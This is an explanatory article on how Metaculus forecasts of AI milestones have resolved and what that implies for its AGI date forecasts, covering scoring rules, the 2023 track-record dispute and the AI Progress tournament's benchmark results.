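# How Metaculus forecasts of AI milestones turned out, and what that says about its AGI dates

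## How a resolved question can test a forecast of AGI

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform started by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Thousands of people use it to put probabilities on future events. The site combines their answers into a single forecast and scores everyone once the outcome is known. It covers health, geopolitics and science, and artificial intelligence (AI) is among its main subjects.

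Two Metaculus questions ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI loosely means a single AI system about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. Journalists and AI researchers often quote the forecast dates, but both questions were still open in mid-2026, so nobody can yet say how accurate the dates are. Metaculus has also asked many shorter-range questions about AI, such as whether an event would happen by a given year, how high the best score on a test would go, or how much computing power the largest training run would use. Many of these now have answers, and comparing them with the forecasts is the closest thing to a test of the AGI dates currently available.

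Metaculus resembles a prediction market, but its users state their probabilities directly instead of trading. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the forecast.

### From opening to resolution

Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose and edit the ones that go live. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked how well the best AI system would do by 2025 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems.)

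The question opened on 13 December 2021. Metaculus hides the combined forecast at first, apparently for two days in this case, so that the earliest answers do not anchor the later ones. After that, anyone could see the combined forecast and revise their own as often as they liked. A prediction stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. Forecasting closed on 1 January 2025, by which time 75 people had taken part. The same day, the administrators gave the resolution, which is the official answer under the question's written criteria, as 0.948, or 94.8% of problems correct. The final forecast that Metaculus recorded had a median of 0.9505, with a quarter of the probability below 0.9287 and a quarter above 0.9715. The range between those outer two figures, called the interquartile range, should contain the outcome half the time.

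Some questions never get an answer. If the facts remain unclear, perhaps because a data source has disappeared, the administrators resolve the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question's wording didn't cover them, they annul it, an option added in April 2023. Nobody receives a score in either case, so these questions are left out of any track record.

Barnett's question was numeric. Metaculus also has binary questions, which are answered yes or no and forecast with a single probability, and date questions, which ask what day something will happen. For numeric and date questions, a forecaster gives a probability distribution over a range of values. Many of these ranges have an open end, so forecasters can put some probability on values beyond it.

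The Metaculus figure people usually quote is the community prediction, a median of the forecasters' predictions that gives more weight to recent ones. If three people predict 80%, 60% and 20% on a binary question, the community prediction is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the lowest forecaster drops to 1%. Metaculus numbers the predictions from oldest to newest and weights number *n* in proportion to e^√n. With 75 forecasters, the newest prediction counts about twelve times as much as the one halfway down the list. The community prediction can therefore move quickly when a few active users change their minds.

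A second, older aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, weighted forecasters by their track record and pushed the result towards the extremes. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, but earlier analyses of the site's record often give figures for both aggregates.

### The two AGI questions

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020, and its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened that August. The first question requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. The second is more demanding. According to the copy of its criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial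 Turing test with images and audio, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and average 90% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. According to a forum post excerpted by Longterm Wiki, it must also reach 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, on the first attempt.

In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with an interquartile range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, with an interquartile range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. The earliest of these dates, 23 September 2026, has since passed, so the figures describe opinion in mid-2026, not in December.

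Earlier copies of the same pages show how far the dates have travelled.

| Copy | Weakly general AI: median (interquartile range) | General AI: median (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | – | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026 to 18 Apr 2038) |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025 to 9 May 2030) | – |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 10 Nov 2027 | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
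| Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | – | Apr 2033 |
| Metaculus, stored 20 June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

In the last two rows, the general AI median falls by more than two years within a few weeks. That is possible, but a stored web page can hold figures older than its storage date, so the June copy may show the median from the spring. The direction of the changes is less doubtful. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared published AGI timelines and found that the Metaculus community had moved its dates later between 2025 and 2026. It also found that every forecaster in its comparison who changed their date between January and April 2026 had moved it earlier, and the Metaculus medians later did the same.

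An open question can provide a little evidence about a forecast before it resolves. In July 2025 the community put a 25% chance on weakly general AI arriving by 28 December 2025. The question was still open the following year, so the arrival date did not fall in that quarter of the distribution. This is very weak evidence about the forecast, because events with a 25% chance fail to happen three times out of four.

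### Accuracy, calibration and bias

Since the AGI dates cannot be scored, the alternative is to score the same pool of forecasters on AI questions that can be. The pool is only loosely the same, because 75 people forecast MATH and about 1,900 have forecast general AI. Skill at predicting test scores also may not carry over to a question about model cars and Turing tests. Three Metaculus staff members, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, analysed the site's AI record for Metaculus in 2023 and acknowledged that good results across all AI questions do not guarantee a good forecast on any particular one. They used the broad record anyway because they had no better comparison.

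That record can be checked for three properties that people often confuse. Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to what happened. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match how often events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time. Directional bias is a tendency to err the same way, for instance by expecting AI progress to be slower than it turns out to be. Bias bears most directly on the AGI dates, because a known bias would be a reason to shift them.

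The usual measure of accuracy for binary questions is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On 64 resolved binary AI questions, the Metaculus staff found an average score of 0.207 for the community prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus prediction.

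A Brier score of 0.207 is weak evidence about calibration, even though it is only slightly better than 0.25. If an event has a 30% chance and the forecaster says 30%, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so hard questions produce bad scores even when the probabilities are exactly right. The staff simulated outcomes for the 64 events, assuming that each one's true probability was the community's average forecast over the question's life. In nearly a quarter of the runs, the score was worse than the actual one. Conversely, a forecaster who says 50% to every question in a set where half the answers are yes is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information.

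For numeric and date questions the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. First rescale the question's range so that it runs from 0 to 1. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to an answer of *x* or less. Then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

where the second term is 0 for values of *x* below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. In effect one asks a binary question at every point of the range ("will the answer be at most *x*?"), takes the Brier score of each, and averages them.

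Suppose the outcome is 0.5 on a range from 0 to 1. A forecast that put all the probability on 0.6 has a squared error of 1 between 0.5 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, so its CRPS is 0.1. The CRPS of any single-value forecast is the distance by which it missed. A forecaster who knew nothing might spread the probability evenly, so that F(x) = x. The CRPS is then the integral of x² from 0 to 0.5 plus the integral of (1 − x)² from 0.5 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Lower scores are better, so this forecaster does slightly better than the confident one who narrowly missed. If the outcome were at either end of the range, the even forecast would score 1/3.

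In the staff analysis, the community prediction had a CRPS of 0.096 on 88 resolved numeric and date questions about AI, compared with 0.172 for a flat forecast. The Metaculus prediction did a little worse than the community, at 0.103. In a discussion below the analysis, a staff member explained that the community had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and that pushing its forecasts further towards the extremes had made this worse.

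The comparison with a flat forecast is somewhat suspect because it depends on the range that the question's author chose. If the range were twice as wide, the same forecast with the same miss would get half the CRPS, while the flat forecast would be spread over values that nobody took seriously. Any sensible crowd forecast will therefore look good if the range is generous.

Both scores also square the error, which removes its sign, so the scores alone can't show whether forecasters underestimated AI. A community that expected 60% on a benchmark and saw 80% can get the same score as one that expected 80% and saw 60%.

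Some calibration checks miss bias too. For example, five of ten benchmark results could fall between the forecast's median and its 75th percentile, and the other five above the 75th. The interquartile range would then contain exactly half the results, as it should, even though all ten were above the median.

### Computing an outcome percentile

The outcome percentile is where the true answer fell in the forecast distribution, so it preserves the direction of the error. On a numeric question, it is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below the value that occurred, which one can read off the cumulative curve.

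For the MATH question, the published quartiles are enough for a good estimate of the outcome percentile. The result, 0.948, is (0.948 − 0.9287) / (0.9505 − 0.9287) = 0.885 of the way from the 25th percentile (0.9287) to the median (0.9505). That range covers 25 percentage points of probability, so the outcome percentile is about 25 + 0.885 × 25 = 47. Progress was slightly slower than the final forecast, but the difference is too small to mean anything.

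An early date means fast progress, so the percentiles for date questions have to be reversed if a high number is always to mean faster progress than forecast. In the mid-2026 forecast, three quarters of the probability lies before 1 November 2029. If weakly general AI arrived on that day, the outcome percentile would therefore be 25 rather than 75. When an answer falls beyond an open end of the range, we can only put limits on the percentile. For example, if the community gave 5% to values above the upper bound and the result was up there, the outcome percentile is between 95 and 100.

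If a forecaster is well calibrated and unbiased, the outcomes of many questions should fall at percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each forecast gives a 10% chance to an answer below its 10th percentile, another 10% to an answer between its 10th and 20th, and so on. If those chances are right, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the scale, whatever the questions are about, so one tally can combine mathematics scores, chip counts and dates.

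Outcomes clustered near both ends of the percentile range mean the forecasts were too narrow, while a cluster in the middle means they were too wide. If the average is well above 50, forecasters expected slower progress than they got. Binary questions allow a cruder version of the same check. If ten events that would each signal fast progress were all forecast at 30%, and many more than three happened, that would suggest forecasters had underestimated the pace.

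Small samples make all of this less certain. Evenly spread percentiles have a standard deviation of about 29, so the average of 20 independent ones will often stray six or seven points from 50 by chance. AI questions also aren't independent. One strong new model can beat the forecasts on half a dozen benchmarks in the same week, and those six results carry less information than six independent ones would.

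A question that asks when something will happen usually resolves when it happens, so the date questions resolved so far are disproportionately those where the event came early, while those about slower events are still open. Counting only the resolved questions will make forecasters' predicted dates look too late, even if the forecasters had no bias.

### Which moment to score

A Metaculus forecast changes over months or years, so all the scores above depend on when it is read. Suppose a binary question stays open for three years and then resolves yes, and the community forecast is 20% during the first year and 90% during the other two. The Brier score is a very poor 0.64 at the opening and an excellent 0.01 at the close. Averaged over time, it is a mediocre 0.22, or (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3.

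The staff analysis used the time average, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. Metaculus does the same for its users' ordinary scores, which are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the true answer. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* also describes a spot score, which is calculated from the forecast at a single moment, normally when the site reveals the community prediction. For the MATH question, that was 15 December 2021, two days after the question opened.

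When a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero in its official averages, which is also what a know-nothing forecast would earn. This stops people from gaming questions that can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the end. It also shrinks the recorded penalty for failing to expect fast progress, which matters particularly for AI. If an event that people expected near the end of a ten-year window happens after one year, their score for that year is averaged with nine years of zeros, so only a tenth of the penalty remains.

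On MATH, the closing median was 0.9505 and the result was 0.948, an error of a quarter of a percentage point. Forecasters had been updating for three years by then and could follow the published scores as they rose, so the closing figure mostly shows that they kept up with the news. The same accuracy would have been remarkable in 2021, when another group's forecasts put the best MATH score for 2025 at little more than 50%.

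Metaculus's time-averaged score for the community on this question was 55.3, on a scale where a flat forecast gets 0 and the best possible score is 183. In late 2023, Metaculus calculated that the average for numeric and date questions across the whole site was 13. The community did well by that standard, but its score combines weeks when nobody could know much with months when the answer was nearly clear.

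The AGI medians are early forecasts. In mid-2026 the median date for general AI was more than four years away, and no leaderboard tracked the whole set of criteria. The fairest comparison is with the community's forecasts on other AI questions when their answers were equally far away. There is less of this evidence than the number of resolved questions suggests, because a question that was open for only six months has no four-year forecast.

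## Yes-or-no and date questions resolved by 2023

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, went through all 259 questions that Metaculus filed under AI. He found 64 that had resolved and had some bearing on the pace of progress: 41 yes-or-no questions, 16 numeric questions and 7 date questions.

For each question, he took the community prediction a quarter of the way from opening to closing. The answer was rarely obvious by then, and this method counts each question only once. Some questions had few predictions at that point, though, with a median of 12 on those from the site's dedicated AI section and 39 on the rest.

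### Developments expected and developments that happened

The 41 yes-or-no questions asked whether some development would occur by a given date. Dillon reversed the few that asked whether something would *not* happen, so that "yes" always meant the development had occurred. All the questions ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days.

The community's probabilities added up to 17.48, which is the number of developments it expected to happen. Only 11 did, so forecasters overestimated progress.

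Dillon then calculated how often a shortfall this large would occur by luck. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, the number of events follows a Poisson binomial distribution, like the number of heads from coins that are all weighted differently. The variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the questions. Dillon put the average of p(1 − p) at 0.2032, so the variance is about 41 × 0.2032 = 8.3 and the standard deviation is about 2.9. The 11 events that occurred are therefore a little over two standard deviations below the expected 17.48. His more precise calculation gave a 2.48% probability of 11 or fewer events.

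That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the outcomes are independent. A good or bad year for AI would shift the chances of many of the 41 developments in the same direction. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of the count would roughly triple, its standard deviation would rise to about 5, and the probability of a count of 11 or fewer would exceed 10%. Dillon therefore treated his 2.48% as a lower bound.

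He also repeated the calculation using the lower quartile of individual forecasts on each question instead of the median. Those probabilities added up to 13.65, and the chance of 11 or fewer events rose to 25%, so the result would not have surprised a forecaster only moderately more sceptical than the crowd.

Some misses had little to do with what AI could do. In at least one case, nobody seemed to have tried to improve on the task. In another, researchers had met the technical standard but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question required. The AGI questions could have the same problem, because somebody has to put a single system through every test.

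The numeric questions did not show the same pattern. Dillon judged that eight outcomes suggested faster or less safe AI development and eight suggested slower or safer development. But the forecasts were too narrow. Only 2 of the 16 outcomes fell inside the interquartile range, which should contain about half. If the questions were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, the chance of two or fewer would be about 0.2%. Both of those questions asked how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which is easier to extrapolate than most things about AI.

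Dillon called this weak evidence that forecasters expected AI developments too soon. The questions were correlated, and he had weighted them equally even though some were much more informative about AI progress than others.

The lean toward "yes" may also have nothing to do with AI. Dillon's earlier *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* covered 798 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions on all topics and a much larger set of forecasts from another site, PredictionBook. On both sites people overestimated the chance of a "yes", and the effect seemed to grow with the time left until resolution. One possible reason is that forecasters hesitate to go below 10% for something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. On questions about whether AI will do something by a given date, a general habit of saying yes too often looks the same as a belief that AI is moving fast.

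### Why early answers dominate the date questions

Taken alone, the seven resolved date questions would suggest the opposite, that forecasters badly underestimated the pace of AI. Six resolved earlier than the community's median date. Five of those resolved before the 25th percentile, which means the community had given each of those events at most a 25% chance of happening so soon.

But perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce a similar record. Suppose 40 date questions open on the same day, and the community correctly gives each event a 25% chance of happening within two years. After two years, about ten questions have resolved, all in the earliest quarter of their forecast distributions, because there hasn't been time for any to resolve later. The other 30 or so are still open, so they don't appear in a list of resolved questions. The list becomes representative only once nearly all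 the questions have resolved, which could take decades if the forecasts extend that far.

Of Dillon's 41 date questions, 34 were still open. To avoid the selection effect, he looked at all 41 and checked how likely the community had thought each was to resolve by the time of his study.

| Chance the community gave to resolution by mid-2021 | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
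| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Using the lowest probability in each band, the community expected at least 5 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 5.75 of the 11 questions in the first three rows to resolve, but only four did. The last row is harder to judge because Dillon had only the quartiles of each forecast and couldn't tell a 20% chance from a 1% chance. The expected number of resolutions among its 30 questions could have been anywhere from almost zero to about seven, and three resolved.

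Including the open questions removes the apparent evidence that forecasters were too slow, and the remaining evidence points slightly the other way. The sample is very small, though, and delays in resolving questions may have distorted it. According to comments on one of the five questions in the top row, the event had arguably already happened. Counting it would bring the number resolved to three out of five, leaving little to explain. The person who wrote many of the site's AI questions also told Dillon that he meant to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he had not done so eighteen months later.

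The yes-or-no questions have a milder version of the same problem. Most can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end, so a list of resolved questions contains too many yeses. Dillon found fewer yeses than forecast despite this bias, which makes the shortfall somewhat more convincing. The bias was probably small, because the questions lasted a median of 77 days.

### The "near chance" dispute of 2023

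Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, used scores from Metaculus's public track-record page to compare the community's accuracy by topic. Averaged over the life of each question, the community's Brier score was 0.126 across all topics but 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so Grilo concluded that the community's probabilities in this category were close to random.

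The community looks slightly worse when compared with the category's base rate. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in Grilo's AI sample resolved "yes", and someone who had answered 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232. This is a demanding comparison because nobody knew the final share in advance, but it shows that a forecaster could score a little below 0.25 just by knowing that most such questions resolve "no".

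A commenter asked how the forecasts had done when read well before the answer. Grilo gave these scores, with the number of questions in brackets:

| Forecast read | All topics, community | AI category, community | AI category, Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) | 0.128 (46) |
| 1 month before | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) | 0.142 (40) |
| 6 months before | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) | 0.119 (21) |
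| 1 year before | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) | 0.107 (13) |
| 3 years before | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) | 0.007 (1) |

A year ahead, the community did slightly worse on AI questions than someone answering 50% to every question. This is the most worrying result in the dispute for judging the AGI dates, but it comes from only 13 questions. The rows also cover different questions, because only those that stayed open for at least a year have a forecast from a year ahead. The three-year row covers a single question, and the probability of the true answer was about 46% in the community forecast and about 92% in the older, weighted aggregate.

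Grilo also tested whether any of 17 features were associated with bad scores. Across 33 AI questions, those with more predictions tended to have worse scores (correlation 0.32, *p* = 0.07). The AGI questions are among the most popular on the site, so if this pattern held up, it would be a reason to trust their forecasts less. But with 17 features tested, one result that strong would be expected by chance.

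Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the staff analysis introduced earlier. The staff objected mainly to the choice of questions, because the figure of 0.237 came from only one of the site's several overlapping AI categories. Pooling four of them gave the 64 yes-or-no questions on which the community scored 0.207. The staff also pointed to the community's results on 88 numeric and date questions.

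Grilo had mentioned the other categories in March and had pooled them by the time of the reply. In April, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) reported a score of 0.210 for the community on 64 questions. For comparison, Grilo scored a simple rule that used only what people could have known when each question opened. If *s* of the *n* earlier questions in the same categories had resolved "yes", the rule gives the new question a (s + 1)/(n + 2) probability of resolving "yes". For example, three yeses in ten earlier questions give 4/12, or 33%.

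| Forecast | "Artificial intelligence" category | All AI categories |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.234 | 0.210 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| Simple rule from earlier questions | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule's row covers somewhat fewer questions than the others because Grilo left out questions that belonged to groups. The community still beat the rule by a similar margin in both columns, which weakens the claim that the community's forecasts were close to random.

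Metaculus wrote that the figure of 0.237 relied on "only a small subset" of its AI questions. That is an exaggeration for the yes-or-no questions, since the figure covered 46 of the 64. The other 18 must have averaged about 0.15 to bring the overall score down to 0.210. The two scores therefore differ because of 18 questions on which the community did about as well as it usually did on other topics.

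The reply's simulation shows that a score of 0.207 does not prove bad calibration, but it does not show that the forecasts were informative. A better reason to think they were is that the community departed from 50% and still scored well below 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Departures that contain no information raise the expected score, and according to Metaculus, a person submitting random probabilities would expect to score 0.33.

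Grilo pointed out that a forecaster would score 0.210 by saying 54.2% for every event that happened and 45.8% for every event that did not, and he argued that replacing 50% with one of those figures would rarely change a decision. But much more useful forecasts can get the same score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% for half the questions and 30% for the other half also scores 0.21, and the difference between 30% and 70% would change plenty of decisions.

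The results on the 88 numeric and date questions support Metaculus more clearly. The community's error score was 44% lower than a flat forecast's (0.096 against 0.172), while on the yes-or-no questions it was 17% lower than a constant 50% forecast's. When the staff resampled the 88 questions to see how much luck could have affected the result, the community did as badly as the flat forecast in fewer than one run in a thousand. Grilo's criticism concerned only probabilities, though, so good numeric forecasts do not rebut it.

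All three people who wrote the reply worked for Metaculus. One reader asked them for the data and code so that others could reproduce the analysis, citing an "obvious conflict of interest" but saying this was not an accusation of error. A staff member pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger unfinished project. The conflict is real but probably didn't affect the main figure, because Grilo, an outsider, had published nearly the same one seven weeks earlier. Grilo's figure also came from Metaculus's track-record page, so it is a check on the staff's choices more than on the underlying data. In March, his separate calculation from downloaded forecasts in the narrower category had given 0.230, close to the 0.237 on the page.

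The staff had more choice about what to emphasise, since they could pool categories or separate them and lead with either aggregate. Other writers made such choices too. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported that forecasters had scored 0.160 on AI, against 0.248 for the simple rule. The 0.160 was the Metaculus prediction's score, and the community prediction scored 0.210. Metaculus has since retired the Metaculus prediction, the better of the two, and the AGI dates that people quote today come from the community prediction.

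### Why the scores do not show the direction of error

Neither side in the dispute had tested whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated the pace of AI progress. Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions show that a Brier score can fail to reveal such a bias. The average score was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 that a perfectly calibrated community would have expected. Yet the same forecasts had predicted 17.5 developments, and only 11 occurred.

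A little algebra explains how both can be true. Take a group of questions that all have a forecast of *p*, and suppose that a share *f* of the events happen. Then

average Brier score = f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = p² + f(1 − 2p)

With perfect calibration, the share of events that happen (*f*) equals the forecast probability (*p*), and the score is *p*(1 − *p*). The actual score is that plus (*f* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). If fewer events happen than expected, *f* − *p* is negative, so the score improves on questions forecast below 50% and worsens on those forecast above 50%. These two effects can cancel.

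For instance, suppose forecasters give 20 events a 30% chance and two happen, and give another 20 events a 70% chance and ten happen. The first group scores 0.13 and the second 0.29. The average is 0.21, the same as perfect calibration would produce, although the forecasters expected 20 of the 40 events to happen and only 12 did.

The calibration check in the reply has a related gap. The staff grouped the forecasts by probability and drew a 50% confidence interval around the share of events that happened in each group. About half the intervals included the forecast, which is roughly what good calibration would produce, but the count doesn't show whether the forecasts outside the intervals were too high or too low.

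The range of questions also makes it harder to tell in which direction the forecasts erred. Metaculus listed AI legislation, export bans, company strategy, funding and the popularity of research fields among their subjects. A "yes" on an export ban is not a sign of fast progress, and the ban may even slow it. To measure the direction of error, someone has to go through the questions by hand and decide which answers mean faster AI, as Dillon did. The Metaculus staff cited his work but said that too few questions had resolved since then to tell whether his conclusions had changed. Two months later, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the direction of error on questions from a single tournament and found that it varied by category.

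### Later audits

No later audit appears to cover all of Metaculus's AI questions. Metaculus staff said in 2023 that they planned more work on accuracy, but the site's analyses from the first half of 2026 mostly concern how well AI systems forecast world events. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed systematic tracking of forecasters' accuracy on AI milestones six to 24 months away as a gap in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 resolved questions and found that people had underestimated AI progress, but its forecasters came from a separate tournament.

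The closest thing to a later platform-wide audit comes from research on a different question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the same forecasting mistakes as one another and as people. He used 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions on all topics that had resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters. The community's Brier score was 0.084, much better than the 0.126 in Grilo's first analysis. The improvement may not be real, because Spiro's figure may simply reflect later forecasts. Grilo's figure averaged over each question's life, and the community's score at resolution was already 0.092 in 2023.

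Unlike the 2023 analyses, Spiro's also gives the direction of error, measured as the average of the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average was +0.250 on 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, meaning forecasters had expected four more yeses than occurred. This fits Dillon's finding. On eight technology questions that resolved after the launch, the average was −0.081, so there were slightly more yeses than forecasters had expected.

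On average in this sample, the community was too optimistic about technology before ChatGPT and too cautious afterwards. The language models also said yes too readily on technology questions, and Spiro suggests that forecasters may have noticed this and corrected for it. He also allows that the mix of questions may have changed or that the shift may be noise. The later group has only eight questions, too few to decide between these explanations. Changing a single answer from yes to no would move its average from −0.081 to +0.044. The technology category also includes questions that have nothing to do with AI.

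## Benchmark scores in the 2020 to 2023 forecasting tournament

The tournament that Prieto analysed in July 2023 avoids the selection effect that biased the earlier date questions. Forecasters predicted numbers for a fixed day or period, so the questions resolved on schedule whether AI progressed quickly or slowly. Nearly half of the resolved questions concerned benchmark scores, which are a more direct sign of AI progress than export bans or funding.

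### How the tournament worked

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. It recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind, another forecasting platform, to collaborate with Metaculus on the tournament. The two sites ran the same questions in parallel, and the rules barred people from entering on both. Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts.

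Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $43,500 in prizes for forecasts and $6,500 for essays on the long-term future of AI. The forecasting had three rounds, each open for about two months.

| Round | Forecasting period | Main date forecast | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | December 2020 to February 2021 | 14 June 2021 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | January to March 2021 | 14 January 2022 | $9,000 |
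| Deep Learning | February to April 2021 | 14 February 2023 | $7,500 |

The remaining $20,000 was for the best forecasters across all three rounds. Forecasting stopped between four months and nearly two years before the answers were known, so the closing forecasts are a much harder test than the closing forecast on MATH, which people could update until the day the question resolved.

To qualify for a prize, a forecaster had to answer every question in a round. This gave Metaculus a complete set of forecasts, but some entrants may have rushed through subjects they knew little about. Only the top five in each ranking won money, which can also encourage forecasters to guess boldly instead of reporting how uncertain they are.

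Some questions were about outcomes up to six years ahead. Metaculus told entrants that these questions would not affect their ranking but might be the most important for understanding the future of AI. The incentives for the two-year questions are less clear, because Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion* gives a prize cut-off of about February 2022, which seems to conflict with a prize for the round that resolved in 2023.

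### Errors that cancelled out

By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. For each one, Prieto took the Metaculus prediction (the older of the site's two aggregates) from when forecasting closed and calculated the outcome percentile. Some of the language benchmarks measure perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, so he reversed the percentiles for those.

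Prieto found no detectable bias across all 69 questions. He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of outcomes that fell below each percentile and the share expected if outcomes were evenly spread. The gap is about 13 percentage points in the spreadsheet he published with his analysis, and with 69 outcomes it would have to reach about 16 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

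The questions fell into four categories, however, and the forecasters did not err in the same direction on all of them. These figures come from a recount of the spreadsheet:

| Category | Resolved questions | Median outcome percentile | Outcomes in the top quarter of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 74 | 15 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Computing hardware and training compute | 10 | 21 | 0 |
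| Numbers of research papers | 17 | 19 | 0 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and research papers. Economic indicators were also slightly below the forecasts, though Prieto could not rule out chance as the cause. The opposite errors roughly cancelled, so the pooled result depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers wrote.

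Prieto tested whether the difference between categories could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average benchmark percentile did not overlap those for papers or compute, and it overlapped the one for economics by only two percentage points. In a regression, all three categories were also significantly lower than benchmarks (*p* < 0.01 for each). Both tests treat the questions as independent, which they were not.

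Prieto raised the possibility that AI was advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it received and its effects on the economy lagged behind. But Prieto doubted that the other categories measured AI progress well. Several compute questions, for example, were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

Forecasters clearly overestimated how many AI papers researchers would post over the longer periods. Their forecasts for the first six months were often close. For example, researchers posted 260 preprints on AI safety and interpretability, and the median forecast was 257. But all 11 counts that ran to 2022 or 2023 came in below the median forecast. For natural language processing, forecasters expected 9,582 preprints in the year to January 2022, and researchers posted 8,066. Prieto explains that forecasters bet on exponential growth continuing,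 but it slowed. The overestimates are little evidence about what AI systems could do, because a field can make faster progress with fewer papers than expected.

Forecasts on two of the ten economic questions were too high because technology shares slumped in 2022. Forecasters expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023, but the question resolved at $1.05 trillion. They also greatly overestimated the price of IGM, a fund that holds technology shares. Without these two questions, the median percentile of the economic group rises from 40 to 47, which indicates almost no bias.

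### Anchoring on the current record

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of photographs used to test how well a system finds everyday objects and draws a box around each one. Its main score, box average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the system finds the objects and places the boxes more accurately.

When the first round closed in February 2021, the median forecast for the best COCO score on 14 June was 57.36, with an interquartile range from 57.32 to 57.61. Forecasters expected the record to stand. About a month later a new paper reported a higher score, and the question resolved at 58.70, the 97th percentile of the forecast.

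The second round asked forecasters to predict the top COCO score as of 14 January 2022. The median forecast was 58.86, with an interquartile range from 57.59 to 62.07. The result was 63.30, at the 93rd percentile of the forecast distribution. The record was about 57.3 early in 2021, so forecasters expected a gain of roughly 1.6 points, and the actual gain was 6. Prieto saw no sudden jump in either period on a chart of COCO scores, so forecasters could have come closer by extending the trend.

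Scores on other image benchmarks also exceeded the forecasts. ImageNet tests whether a system can name the main object in a photograph. Forecasters expected the best accuracy in January 2022 to be 86.91%, and it was 88.30%, at the 92nd percentile of the forecast. PASCAL-Context requires a system to label every part of an image. The forecast for June 2021 had a narrow interquartile range, from 58.94 to 59.01, and the result was 60.50. The forecast for February 2023 was 63.56, and the result was 68.87.

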